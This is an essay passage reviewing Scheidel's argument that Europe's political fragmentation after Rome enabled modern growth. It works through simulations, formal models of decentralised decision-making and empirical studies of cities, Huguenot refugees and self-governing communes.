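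Landed elites came to have most of the soldiers in the former western provinces of Rome because the tax system there gradually disappeared. A king who cannot collect taxes has to reward his fighters with land. The fighters then have their own income and their own men, and he has little hold over them except their oaths. In China, a new dynasty could restore the land tax and use it to pay soldiers who answered to the court.

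Kings lost religious authority for a related reason. Scheidel argues that the Church interfered with rulers where they were too weak to tax, control their elites or coerce their rivals. Rulers in western Europe were usually this weak, and popes could play one against another. Christianity was not inherently hostile to empire, since Byzantium and Russia both made it serve one.

Scheidel thus connects division within states to division between them. Because rulers had lost control of tax, arms and religion at home, none of them could unite the continent. Koyama explains that even after winning the war, a conqueror would have had to create a tax system from scratch, destroy the local nobles, crush the independent cities and subordinate the Church. Mann and Jones disagreed about which kind of division did more for Europe, but in Scheidel's account, division within states helped keep the continent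 divided into many of them.

### Mountains, farmland and the steppe

Scheidel also uses geography to explain why Europe was prone to this and China was not. He accepts a version of the idea, made popular by the scientist Jared Diamond, that Europe is "fractured land", cut up by mountains, forests and a jagged coast. But he gives more weight to distance from the steppe, the belt of grassland that runs from Manchuria to what is now Romania.

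The steppe matters because nomads there bred horses and learned to shoot from horseback, which made small populations very dangerous to their farming neighbours. Farmers within reach needed a large state to hold the nomads off. The nomads had to form large confederations to extract goods from a large state, so each side pushed the other to grow. Turchin calls the results mirror empires. In a similar model by Koyama and two colleagues, one severe threat from one side favours a single empire, and several milder threats favour several states. Western Europe was far from the steppe, while eastern Europe was closer and produced the Russian empire.

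Statistical evidence supports this. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) re-examined a simulation that Turchin and others published in 2013 to predict where large states would appear. The full model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the historical map, and the best single predictors were horse warfare and distance from the steppe.

Turchin thinks terrain explains nothing about the contrast between Europe and China. Rome fed itself with grain shipped across the Mediterranean, so inland seas can unite a region as easily as divide it. The plain of northern Europe runs from Bordeaux to Russia without a serious barrier. About a third of China's traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. Still, the 2013 simulation explained only 48 per cent of the variation when it left out elevation. Elevation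 could matter for the Old World as a whole without explaining the contrast between Europe and China, but this result makes it harder to dismiss terrain altogether.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a simulation to test the fractured-land idea directly. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, roughly a day's walk. In 1000 BC every hexagon is an independent state. The simulation then moves forward in five-year steps to AD 1500. Fertile hexagons are more likely to get into border wars, because they are more tempting to seize. If state *i* fights state *j*, its chance of taking the disputed hexagon is

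*Y<sub>i</sub>* / [(*Y<sub>i</sub>* + *Y<sub>j</sub>*) × (1 + *d*)]

where *Y* is the total farm productivity of each state and *d* measures how difficult the ground is to conquer because of ruggedness, heat or cold. On easy ground *d* is zero, and two equal states each win half the time. In a hexagon more rugged than 90 per cent of the others, *d* is at least 2. At exactly 2, each state wins one time in six, and two-thirds of wars end with no conquest. Border hexagons can also secede, and they do so more often from states with long frontiers.

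The researchers ran this 30 times and scored each region on an index that reaches 1 when a single state holds the whole region. They then removed geographical differences to see which mattered.

| Version of the simulation | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| All differences included | Passes 0.5 around AD 500 and approaches 1 by 1500 | Still only about 0.2 in 1500 |
| Barriers of terrain, climate and sea removed | Unites early | Unites a few centuries later |
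| Farmland made equally productive everywhere | Almost the same as with all differences | Almost the same as with all differences |
| Both removed | Unites at a pace comparable with Europe's | Unites at a pace comparable with China's |

China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, leaving the great northern plain open. A state that wins the plain has the resources to overwhelm the others. Europe has no such centre, because mountains separate its best farming regions, much as Jones had argued. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that terrain is sufficient but not necessary to explain the contrast, since uneven farmland also makes China unite first in their model. But Scheidel's argument requires Europe to stay divided, and without the terrain barriers, uneven farmland only delayed its unification.

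The steppe matters less in the model than Scheidel and Turchin would expect. Adding it made China unite slightly faster and changed little else. But Turchin noticed that a 2020 draft wrongly placed only one of its 49 centres of unification near Xian, historically the most common centre. In the 2023 version, the plain around Xian appears among the origins of Chinese empires once the researchers add the steppe and the region's soft, easily worked soils. Terrain and farmland may therefore explain why China united so readily, while the steppe and the soils help explain where unification began.

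The simulation is useful evidence that Europe's division had deep causes. It is not fully independent evidence for Scheidel, because Koyama worked on it and cites it in support of the book in his review. The simulated states have no taxes, churches or alliances, so the simulation cannot test Scheidel's account of how those powers became separate. It also does not test whether division made anyone richer.

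### Did growth depend on the lack of an empire?

Scheidel takes the rival explanations of the Great Divergence in turn and argues that each one needs a divided Europe. Byzantium, the surviving half of the Roman Empire, did not adopt the parliaments, guilds, self-governing towns and public debt that some historians credit. The market for ideas that Mokyr describes worked because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another. Historians who credit colonies still have to explain why Europeans went to such lengths to get them. Scheidel argues that competing states had strong reasons to pay for voyages, and that trading cities such as Genoa supplied the ships and the skills. The Roman navy had no such rivals and patrolled for pirates instead.

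Scheidel contrasts this with the huge fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent into the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century. These voyages are often cited as evidence that China could have done what Europe did. Scheidel calls them "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The court launched them at enormous cost, mainly for prestige, and they brought no tangible benefit. They stopped when political preferences at court changed.

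Stopping the voyages was less obviously a mistake than Scheidel suggests. If they wasted money, the court corrected an error quickly, which a committee of competing interests might not have done. The harm came from the court's monopoly, which left nobody else in China able to try a cheaper or more profitable kind of voyage. Emperors at various times banned private foreign trade and the building of large ocean-going ships. These bans are better evidence of that harm than the end of the voyages, because a government that only gives up its own project still leaves others free to try.

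The claim that every leading explanation depends on division is strongest for institutions, science and colonies. It is weaker for coal, because northern England would have had coal under any government, although an empire might have used less of it. Late marriage, which some historians credit for north-western Europe's higher incomes, is also hard to trace to the absence of a dominant empire. Scheidel maintains that even explanations based on population and wages presuppose European forms of state. But he could mean that growth would have been impossible under an empire, or only that it would have happened differently, and only the first would make division necessary for growth.

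This step is also in tension with the earlier ones. Showing that an empire would have prevented modern growth requires imagining Europe with an empire, but Scheidel has just argued that no small change to history could have produced one. His argument therefore relies most on a kind of counterfactual that, by his own standard, historians should trust least. He can still compare Europe with real empires such as Byzantium and China, but there are few of them, and they differed from western Europe in many other ways. In an essay on the book, also titled *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel (2020) argues more cautiously that had Rome survived or been replaced, Europe would "most likely" have missed its path to modernity. That is easier to defend than the book's claim of an indispensable precondition.

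A surviving Rome might also have done well. The empire had good roads and ports, large specialised industries, and a single currency over an enormous area. The main centres of oil, wine and pottery production moved from province to province, which suggests that producers within the empire competed. Its fall in the West began a recession that lasted at least four centuries, and much of Europe's economy returned for a while to a pre-Iron Age level of sophistication. On this optimistic view, a peaceful market of that size might have reached modern science and industry earlier than the warring kingdoms did. Similarly, Napoleon's empire might well have supported science better than the old monarchies that replaced it in 1815. But Rome had about two hundred years of relative peace at its height and did not come near sustained growth from new inventions. That makes the optimistic view doubtful,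 but does not rule it out for an empire that lasted another thousand years.

Even if Scheidel is right that the lack of an empire on Rome's scale was necessary, it was not sufficient, since Europe went without one for more than a thousand years before growth took off. Turchin points out that Southeast Asia and southern India, like Europe, were sheltered from the steppe and seldom came under very large empires, yet neither industrialised first. One possible difference is the size of the states. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues contrast Europe's medium-sized states with the many small and fragile ones of Southeast Asia. Koyama adds that the city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy grew rich but became less and less able to pay for their own defence. If that is the explanation, Europe needed a set of medium-sized states that could survive one another, a much more specific condition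 than the absence of a Rome-sized empire.

Rome may also have helped, because it left western Europe with Christianity and with Latin as a common language for the educated. Mann and Jones thought that a shared culture helped the divided continent prosper. Scheidel asks whether Europe would have done as well if Rome had never existed. He suspects that competition mattered more than the cultural unity Rome left behind, but he accepts that counterfactuals cannot settle this.

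Koyama finds the book fairly persuasive and has made similar arguments himself. His main complaint is that nobody can yet say how much fragmentation mattered. It plausibly contributed to many developments in Europe, but historians cannot tell where it was critical and where it was one cause among several. He also objects that Scheidel studies India and the Middle East less closely than Europe and China, partly because there is less research to draw on. This gap is serious because Scheidel places those two regions between the extremes, so if division brings growth, we would expect to see a partial effect there. Nor has anyone given a permanently divided China the kind of counterfactual analysis that Scheidel gives Europe.

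Turchin accepts that competition between states was decisive, and explains it as a form of selection. Rulers, nobles and commoners would all rather not make sacrifices for one another. Under constant threat of war, states whose people failed to cooperate disappeared, and the survivors copied whatever worked for their neighbours. He cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that Chinese gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when China was divided and stagnated when it was united. This supports Scheidel's case because it compares division and unity within one civilisation.

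But Turchin is not convinced that the division of power inside states did much for Europe's development. He cites Poland-Lithuania, whose neighbours carved it up in the eighteenth century after it lost the capacity to cooperate internally. Power there was so divided that a single member of parliament could block all legislation. If Turchin is right, a fused regime surrounded by strong rivals should suffer a much smaller penalty than Mann's theory implies.

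## How could divided power speed up invention and correct mistakes?

Turchin thinks that most of the benefit Europe got from division came from rivalry between states. To judge that, we need to know how division could produce inventions or correct mistakes. Economists and historians have proposed several mechanisms. Some work only between rival states, but others need only two people in the same country who can each start a project without the other's permission.

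### Several courts, several attempts

Suppose an inventor needs a court's money, and each court has a 0.2 probability of backing him. In an empire with one court, his chance of getting the money is 0.2. On a continent with five courts that decide independently, all five turn him down with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, so his chance that at least one backs him is about 0.67. Columbus had this advantage. The king of Portugal turned him down in the 1480s, but he could go on to Spain, whose rulers hesitated for years and then paid for his voyage in 1492.

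Division makes it more likely that at least one court will try a new idea, but it does not make any one court more open to new ideas. If every ruler has a one-in-five chance of backing an idea, and five courts rule equal populations, then on average a fifth of the people live under a ruler who backs it. The average is the same for a single empire, because its whole population lives under such a ruler one time in five. If the other states cannot copy a success, most of the divided continent still goes without it.

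The economist Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, makes a similar argument about political authority. He compares rulers to investment managers. If one manager invests all of a society's wealth, the average result is the same as if twenty managers of similar ability each invested a share, but the results vary much more. Centralised countries should therefore be among both the best and the worst performers. Sah thinks this fits the decades after 1945. He says, without giving figures, that most developing countries had highly centralised governments and that, with a handful of exceptions, they did badly. Admirers of strong government point to the successes of South Korea and Singapore.

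Wide variation matters more if good and bad rulers don't cancel out over time, and Sah gives reasons why they might not. A very bad ruler can push a country below a threshold, for instance by destroying its credit abroad, and his successors then have to work with what is left. Bad leaders are also worse at choosing good successors. If the leader makes all the appointments, one bad choice of leader can lead to bad appointments throughout the organisation.

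The figure of 0.67 holds only if the courts decide independently, but real courts seldom do so completely. Suppose that half of all new ideas offend a doctrine that all five courts share, so none will back them, and that each court independently backs each of the other ideas with probability 0.4. A single court still backs a fifth of all ideas, but the chance that at least one of the five will back an idea falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>) = 0.46. If all five courts follow the same adviser, that chance is 0.2, the same as for a single court. Each court must also be able to afford the project, and a telescope is easier to afford than an ocean-going fleet.

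An emperor could get some of the same benefit by giving five governors their own budgets and leaving them alone. But he would have to choose governors who disagreed with him, and most people who owe their job to an emperor try to guess what he wants.

Separate attempts also make mistakes easier to recognise. After a bad harvest, a government can blame the weather, and its subjects may be unable to tell whether a new tax was the real cause. The excuse is much less convincing if a neighbouring country had the same weather and a good harvest.

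### One approval or two

Five courts will back more good ideas than one, but also more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out when the gain from the extra good ideas outweighs the loss from the extra bad ones. They compare two ways to organize a pair of reviewers. In what they call a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project. In a polyarchy, either can approve it alone, so an idea that one reviewer rejects gets a second chance. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

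Suppose each reviewer approves good projects with probability 0.7 and bad ones with probability 0.3.

| Rule | Share of good projects accepted | Share of bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Both must approve (hierarchy) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Either may approve (polyarchy) | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy decide differently only when the reviewers disagree, which with these numbers happens for 42 per cent of the good projects and 42 per cent of the bad ones. If there are 100 of each, and a success gains as much as a failure loses, the two tie, with a net gain of 49 − 9 = 40 for the hierarchy and 91 − 51 = 40 for the polyarchy. If a success gains three times what a failure loses, the polyarchy wins by 222 to 138. Good projects may be much rarer than this, though. If nine in ten are bad, the polyarchy does better only when a success gains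 more than nine times what a failure loses.

Inventions can pay off this unevenly. Sah says returns vary far more from innovative projects than from routine ones. Many innovative projects lose the whole investment, and a few bring in extraordinary sums. He also suspects that reviewers undervalue unfamiliar ideas. If each reviewer approves only 40 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 16 per cent of the good projects and the polyarchy 64 per cent. The polyarchy then does better, by 45 to 15, even if a good project gains only as much as a bad one loses. One of Sah's examples is the photocopier. Almost every large office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for it. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, now one of the most famous in finance, before one of them reversed its decision.

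The case for requiring a second approval is much stronger when a failure can do more harm than losing investors' money, as when a faulty dam drowns people who never invested in it.

A polyarchy also becomes less selective as it grows. If any one of five reviewers can approve a project, they accept nearly all the good projects but also 83 per cent of the bad. A committee of the same five deciding by majority vote would accept 84 per cent of the good projects and only 16 per cent of the bad. If there are equal numbers of good and bad projects, the independent reviewers do better than the committee only when a success gains more than about four times what a failure loses. An emperor with a frank and competent council could therefore choose projects better than five separate kings, as long as the possible gains were modest. His council would do worse with the rare idea that most sensible people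 think is absurd.

These calculations assume that reviewers keep the same standards whichever rule they work under, but Sah and Stiglitz argue that they would not. In a polyarchy, each reviewer knows that nobody will check his approvals and that others have already rejected some of the projects he sees, so he becomes stricter. In one case they solve fully, with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy then earns more whenever fewer than half of the available projects are good. With fixed standards, a poor supply of projects had favoured the hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz think that bad ideas usually outnumber good ones, in which case this result would favour divided societies. But it depends on a particular pattern of errors, so it only weakly supports a general conclusion.

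Dividing power may also affect how many ideas people have. An inventor who expects a long chain of officials to refuse him may not try, so a hierarchy would have to offer larger rewards to get the same effort.

Dividing power does not always produce a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz compare reviewers to the parts of an electrical circuit. In a polyarchy they are in parallel, so one approval is enough, but in a hierarchy they are in series, so any of them can block a project. Poland-Lithuania had many independent holders of power, but its parliamentary veto put them in series. A guild that can forbid a machine, a bishop who can forbid a book about it and a king who can forbid both are also in series, and an inventor might be better off with the king alone. Having many people who can approve an invention helps only if the others cannot overrule them. Turchin's Polish example is therefore good evidence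 against giving everyone a veto, but much weaker evidence about whether separate powers can help when each can act on its own.

### Exit and the market for ideas

A king who thinks an idea is foolish will usually let its author try elsewhere. If he thinks it is dangerous, he may lock the author up or burn the book, so the author needs somewhere else to go.

Mokyr's theory of the market for ideas, set out in a 2017 book, explains how divided power helped European science. Scholars competed for readers and reputation in what they called the Republic of Letters, a network that spread across the continent through correspondence and print. Koyama explains that this network rested on a fortunate combination of political division and cultural unity. Division gave unorthodox thinkers somewhere to flee and kept their opponents from coordinating across borders. The shared culture let scholars across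 Europe criticise one another's work.

Political division and a shared scholarly culture would each have done much less without the other. A philosopher who fled to a country where nobody could read his books, or would accept his kind of evidence, would have been safe but had no audience. In a unified empire with a common literary language, he would have had a large audience, but no printer could have helped him once he offended the court. Qing scholars had such an audience, but their court carried out literary inquisitions.

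An author could sometimes evade censors by sending only a manuscript abroad, as Galileo did. After the Roman Inquisition condemned him in 1633, he spent the rest of his life under house arrest, mostly outside Florence. The Inquisition could frighten Italian printers, but it had no authority in the Protestant Dutch Republic, where a printer in Leiden published his *Two New Sciences* in 1638.

Exit can also restrain rulers from plundering the people who stay, as Jones argued. The Cato Institute review cites Scheidel's example of traders who pushed down tolls because they could choose among several routes. As with reviewers, this works only if the routes are in parallel. A merchant who had to follow one river through six lordships paid six tolls, so he might have preferred a single emperor.

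This works only if people can leave and someone elsewhere wants them. Scholars and merchants often met both conditions. Serfs could not legally leave, and landowners could not take their land with them. Even rival rulers may both refuse to shelter certain fugitives, particularly people who question the authority of rulers in general.

Emigration may do less to correct a government's mistakes than to keep ideas alive. A king who loses tax revenue may change his policy, but he may also be pleased to see his critics go. The people who leave are often the ones who would have pushed hardest for reform. A persecuting country can then keep its bad policy for generations while its neighbours benefit from the people it drove out, as happened to some extent when the Huguenots left France.

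Provinces of a single state can offer some of the same choices. A manufacturer can move from a high-tax province to a low-tax one. But someone the central government wants to silence has to leave the state, because its police can follow him to any province.

### Rulers who fear new techniques

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that a ruler may oppose a technique that makes his country richer, even though he could tax the extra income, because he fears losing his throne. New industries can enrich merchants who want a share of power, or bring together workers who might revolt. They call this the political replacement effect. They cite the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote that people in power in Austria-Hungary came to see railways as carriers of revolution.

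In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rulers who block new techniques are those with a moderate advantage over their challengers. They can disappoint their subjects and stay in power, but they would not survive the upheaval that a new technique would bring. The most secure rulers allow new techniques, though nobody can force them to, because they have nothing to fear from them. Rulers with hardly any advantage also allow them, because their subjects will otherwise replace them.

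In the model, a new technique multiplies output by *α*. If the ruler adopts it, he keeps power with probability ½ + *μ*. If he blocks it, he keeps power with probability ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1). Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1. Here *μ* is the ruler's advantage over challengers, and *γ*, which is at least 1, multiplies that advantage when nothing changes. The term *α* − 1 is there because his subjects know a new ruler would adopt the technique, so they have more to gain by removing one who refuses. The ruler adopts the technique if *α* times his chance of keeping power with it is at least his chance of keeping power without it.

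The table shows three rulers who face the same technique, which would raise output by 20 per cent (*α* = 1.2), with *γ* = 3.

| Ruler's advantage (*μ*) | Chance of survival if he adopts | Value of adopting | Chance of survival if he blocks, which is also the value of blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (insecure) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| 0.25 (half-secure) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Blocks |
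| 0.5 (fully secure) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A foreign enemy can lead the half-secure ruler to adopt the technique. In an extension of the model, a more productive country is harder to conquer. Suppose his country has a two-thirds chance of escaping conquest without the technique and a 0.8 chance with it. Adopting is now worth 1.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.72 to him and blocking is worth 0.67, so he adopts. But if the technique raised output by only 10 per cent, he would still block it, however dangerous the enemy, because the extra protection would be too small to make up for the risk at home.

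Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret nineteenth-century Europe. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrial output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1860, Britain was at 64, Germany at 15, Austria-Hungary at 11 and Russia at 8. By 1913, Germany had reached 85 but Russia only 20. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British aristocrats could accept industry because the House of Lords protected them, and that Prussian landowners came to accept it once they had allied politically with industrialists. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were less secure and had more to lose, since landowners there still profited from feudal labour. Russia's rulers came to accept industrialisation after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and Japan's did so after American warships appeared off their coast. The Russian court's earlier fears were reasonable, since industrialisation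 brought unrest to the cities and revolution followed in 1905.

This reading is plausible, but nobody can measure *μ* directly. The tsar had a large army and no parliament, so an observer in 1840 might easily have thought him more secure than an English lord. Calling him half-secure may rest on our knowing that Russia industrialised late. Acemoglu and Robinson call their own historical interpretations speculative.

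Outside threats can also produce a narrow kind of progress, because a ruler who fears invasion has a good reason to want better guns, but not necessarily better looms or freer universities. Acemoglu and Robinson cite evidence that the Prussian state in the early nineteenth century was interested mainly in industries with military uses and was suspicious of railways at first.

The model shows that fused power does not always lead a ruler to block new techniques. A ruler who is completely secure could welcome every invention, and a foreign threat may do little to change his behaviour. If separate powers at home, such as courts and a parliament, limit what a ruler can take from his position, he loses less when he is replaced, so he has less reason to block a technique that might lead to his replacement.

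### Who stops a failing project?

Somebody has to stop a project if it goes badly. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that a failing project will get more money instead of closing. Even a sensible funder may make such rescues, though they can look like favouritism or weakness.

Suppose a state bank puts 10 million into a factory that turns out to be a poor investment. Finishing it would take another 10 million, and it would then earn 13 million. The bank would not have funded the factory if it had known this at the start, because the factory costs 20 million in total and earns only 13 million. But once the first 10 million is spent, the bank does better by spending another 10 million to get 13 million back, so it pays. A manager who knows from the start that his plan is poor can predict this, and he will apply for the money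 anyway if he would enjoy running a factory.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, argue that having many separate lenders can solve this problem. A small lender cannot pay for the second stage alone, so he must bring in another and share the proceeds. He then has less reason to monitor the factory carefully, so it earns less. If it would now earn only 9 million, nobody will put in another 10 million, and it closes. The first lender still loses his money. The benefit is that managers with poor plans learn not to apply for loans.

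A single funder can also close a project, as the Ming court did with its ocean voyages. But it has trouble convincing managers beforehand that it will, because they know a rescue may look sensible once the project is in trouble.

Separate lenders will sometimes close the wrong projects. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that decentralised credit puts too much weight on quick returns. A project that would be very profitable after fifteen years may look much like a failure after five, and a lender who cannot wait will avoid both. A state that can fund projects for longer has an advantage with slow ones, provided it can tell which are worth funding.

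A funder who cannot stop bad projects later will try to keep them out at the start. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, show that this makes heavy bureaucratic review a reasonable choice, but that such review rejects promising projects and delays innovation. The soft budget constraint can therefore push a regime towards the kind of hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz describe. Heavy review does little harm if the project copies a steelworks that already runs well in another country, because officials can judge the plans. If nobody has built anything like it, officials have little evidence to judge by, and it would be better to start ten small trials and stop nine of them. This may help explain why a regime could be good at catch-up growth but bad at frontier growth.

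Having several banks helps only if each can refuse a minister's order to rescue another's client, which usually means that the government must not control them all. Competition among local governments can also discourage rescues. In *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Qian and Roland (1996) argue that when capital can move, a local government gives up more by rescuing a failing factory, because it has less left to spend on attracting new investment. Letting only the central government create money also helps, because a province then cannot print what it needs to save a local favourite.

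The same reasoning applies more loosely to failed policies, because the theory is about credit. A ruler who has staked his reputation on a farm policy may keep supporting it because admitting failure would hurt him more than continuing. An opposition party, an independent court or a newspaper has no such stake, and may gain by exposing the failure. Correcting mistakes this way requires separate powers inside the state, and a second government department is a poor substitute if the same ruler can dismiss its head.

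### What kind of division each mechanism needs

A fused regime can imitate some of these arrangements, for example by paying rival laboratories to work on the same problem or letting several banks compete. But the ruler can withdraw people's permission to act independently, and he is most likely to do so when an idea threatens him. The table's claim that separate decision-makers are enough therefore applies to ideas that the ruler does not mind.

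| Mechanism | Division it needs | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Only separate decision-makers, each with a budget | They judge differently, and others can copy what works |
| A second chance for rejected ideas | Only separate decision-makers, none with a veto over the rest | Successes gain enough to pay for the extra failures |
| Exit and the market for ideas | Rival states, though provinces may be enough for firms and capital | A shared intellectual culture, and people who are able to move |
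| Outside threat | Rival states | The technique protects the ruler from enemies more than it endangers him at home |
| Closing failed projects | Only separate lenders, if the government lets them refuse a rescue; otherwise separate powers inside the state | Few of the good projects are slow to pay |
| Exposing failed policies | Separate powers inside the state | Critics have something to gain and can reach the public |

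## What do tests on history before 1800 show?

Europe and China differed in crops, family customs, religion and coalfields as well as politics, and China was much closer to the steppe. With only two cases, anyone can credit the result to whichever difference they choose. Adding India, the Islamic world and Southeast Asia still gives only a handful of cases, each with its own peculiarities.

Political division did not arise at random, either. The mountains and coasts that kept European states apart also affected what people grew and how they traded. Growth can also affect borders. A rich town can pay for walls and soldiers, so the small states of Flanders and northern Italy may have survived because their towns were already prosperous. Division would then be correlated with growth even if it did not cause growth.

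Economists have tried to get around this by studying variation within Europe and within China. A city keeps its river and soil when its ruler changes, so they can compare its growth under successive rulers. But each such study tests only one part of the argument.

### Cities that changed hands

War between European states ruined many cities. Schönholzer writes in *The entrepreneurial state*, an essay for Works in Progress, that anyone who credits conflict with making Europe rich has to find a benefit large enough to make up for the damage. He thinks the benefit was that effective states tended to win.

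*Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) tests this on 2,182 cities between 1100 and 1850. About four in five of them changed hands at least once. The borders come from a historical atlas with ten maps for every year, whose makers tried to show who controlled a place rather than who claimed it. The population figures are much sparser, with one per century up to 1700 and one every fifty years after that.

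Two kinds of change let them separate costs from benefits. During the Thirty Years' War, the atlas shows Prague passing from the Habsburgs to Sweden and back within two years. Prague ended the century under the state it had started with, so its experience is informative only about the disruption. Nancy passed to France for decades, so its later growth also reflects French government. Schönholzer and Weese combine all such cases with a method that labour economists use to separate a worker's own skill from the effect of his employer. Leaving out the error term, it is

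log *P<sub>it</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>t</sub>* + *ψ<sub>j</sub>* + *βS<sub>it</sub>*

where *P* is the population of city *i* in period *t*. The term *α* covers whatever is permanent about the city, such as its harbour, and *γ* covers events that affected the whole continent. *S* is 1 if the city changed hands during the period, so *β* is the cost of disruption. The term of most interest is *ψ*, which measures how large cities tended to be under state *j* once the other terms are accounted for. Researchers can estimate it separately from *α* only because cities moved between states.

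Switching from one state to another reduced a city's population by about 11 per cent on average. The loss was about 16 per cent when the two states were at war and 9 per cent when they were not. For cities that switched only once or twice, the estimated loss is 29 per cent, but no clear loss remained a period later. Similar cities that ended up under a new state gained about 24 per cent, and that gain lasted. The 24 per cent excludes the loss from disruption, so a city did not see the full gain at first. When Schönholzer and Weese estimate both effects across the whole sample, the immediate loss of 11 per cent is larger than the immediate gain of 7 per cent.

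They also find that a city that changed states typically went to one whose *ψ* was about 9 per cent higher. Roughly half of this improvement came from a general rise in the quality of states over time, and the other half from better states taking cities from worse ones. This second effect is the selection between states that Turchin described. It bears more on the adaptation penalty than on invention, because a bad government that never reformed could still lose its cities to a better one.

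Schönholzer and Weese also test whether conquerors simply chose cities that were about to boom. They look at cities that changed hands together with at least ten or twenty others, when the prospects of any one city are unlikely to have mattered much, and find about the same gains. Cities that changed hands early in a period also grew about twice as fast as those that did so late, as we would expect if the new government caused the growth.

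A more serious weakness is that Schönholzer and Weese infer *ψ*, the quality of a government, from the size of its cities instead of observing it directly. A state that held Atlantic ports when Atlantic trade grew rapidly could therefore look well governed. Their results hold when they allow each modern country its own trend, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also compare *ψ* with outside evidence, and find that among 26 states, ten more years of parliamentary sessions per century go with cities about 8 per cent larger. Four measures of sound public finance show the same pattern, though none is statistically significant alone. These are only correlations, but they suggest that *ψ* captures something about government.

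The link with parliaments also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of division between states. British cities had some of the clearest gains, partly because the atlas counts the arrival of William of Orange in 1688 and the union with Scotland in 1707 as changes of state. William arrived with a Dutch army, but 1688 was also a victory of Parliament over the king, which changed the division of power inside England. The general pattern holds without the British cities.

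Cities in Spain, Portugal, northern Italy and south-eastern Europe did badly, and most French cities saw little improvement. The gains also shrank with repeated changes of state. One or two changes left a city better off on balance, but with three or more the harm began to outweigh the benefits.

An expanding empire could have brought some of the same gains, since a city benefits from a better ruler whether or not he goes on to conquer all the other states. But once he has conquered them, no better state is left to take the city if his successors govern badly.

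### Refugees and the looms of Prussia

People came under new governments by emigrating as well as by conquest. About 200,000 Huguenots fled France after Louis XIV banned their religion in 1685. Between 16,000 and 20,000 of them went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a poor country of about 1.5 million people that had not recovered from the Thirty Years' War. They brought stocking looms, cotton printing and new ways of dyeing cloth. Much of this was tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words or pass on, so it could hardly have reached Prussia without them.

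Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, tests whether the effects were still visible more than a century later. He combines lists of the refugees in 1700 with a register of Prussia's 750 textile manufactories in 1802, and compares manufactories with the same number of workers and looms and the same value of materials. Output in 1802 was about 1.5 per cent higher for each extra percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700. The average host town was 5.8 per cent Huguenot, which implies an advantage of about 9 per cent. Productivity also fell with distance from a Huguenot colony.

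The refugees might have settled in towns that were going to prosper anyway. Hornung argues that officials steered them to places with empty houses, and that towns had lost people in the war largely because of plague, which had little to do with their economic prospects. He therefore uses wartime population losses as an instrument, which means he uses only the part of the Huguenot share that those losses can predict. His most complete version covers 186 manufactories in 71 towns and gives an effect of about 1.7 per cent for each percentage point of Huguenot share, close to the simple comparison.

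But this instrument is weak. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of how well an instrument predicts, should be at least 10 but ranges from 3.7 to 5.7, so the estimates are unreliable. The F-statistic rises to 15 when Hornung counts the number of Huguenots in textile trades instead of their share of the population, and the result again matches the simple comparison. Prussian rulers were also trying to repopulate the same empty towns by other means. If those towns also received other settlers or royal favours, the method would credit the benefits to the Huguenots, even with a strong instrument.

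The study is reasonable evidence that knowledge survived persecution because its holders could cross a border. It measures catch-up growth, since the techniques already existed in France, and that growth was slow. The Prussian state subsidised many Huguenot manufactories that soon failed for lack of customers. The skills spread mainly through native apprentices whom the refugees trained, often because their contracts required it.

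This case gives much less support to Jones's idea that the threat of exit restrains rulers. Louis expected to lose only debtors and people without property or skills. He made leaving punishable by imprisonment, slavery or death, and France did not restore Protestants' legal status until 1787. Prussia also benefited without having divided power at home. Its ruler recruited the refugees, chose many of their destinations and lent them money. A ruler with great authority over his own subjects can evidently benefit from another ruler's intolerance, as long as the two are independent.

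### Towns that governed themselves

Many medieval towns won the right to govern themselves. These towns, called communes, had councils that regulated trade and taxes and limited what a bishop, lord or king could do there. Serafinelli and Tabellini (2022), in *Creativity over time and space*, ask whether communes produced more creative people. They use a database of 21,906 people born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries who became known for work in the arts, scholarship, science or business.

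In the century when a city became a commune, births of notable people per thousand inhabitants rose by about a quarter of the average, and they rose further in the next century. There was no sign of an increase beforehand. The effect is small in absolute terms, at less than one extra notable birth per century for a city of average size, about 12,000 people. The inflow of notable people nearly doubled, so self-government seems to have attracted talent as well as nurtured it.

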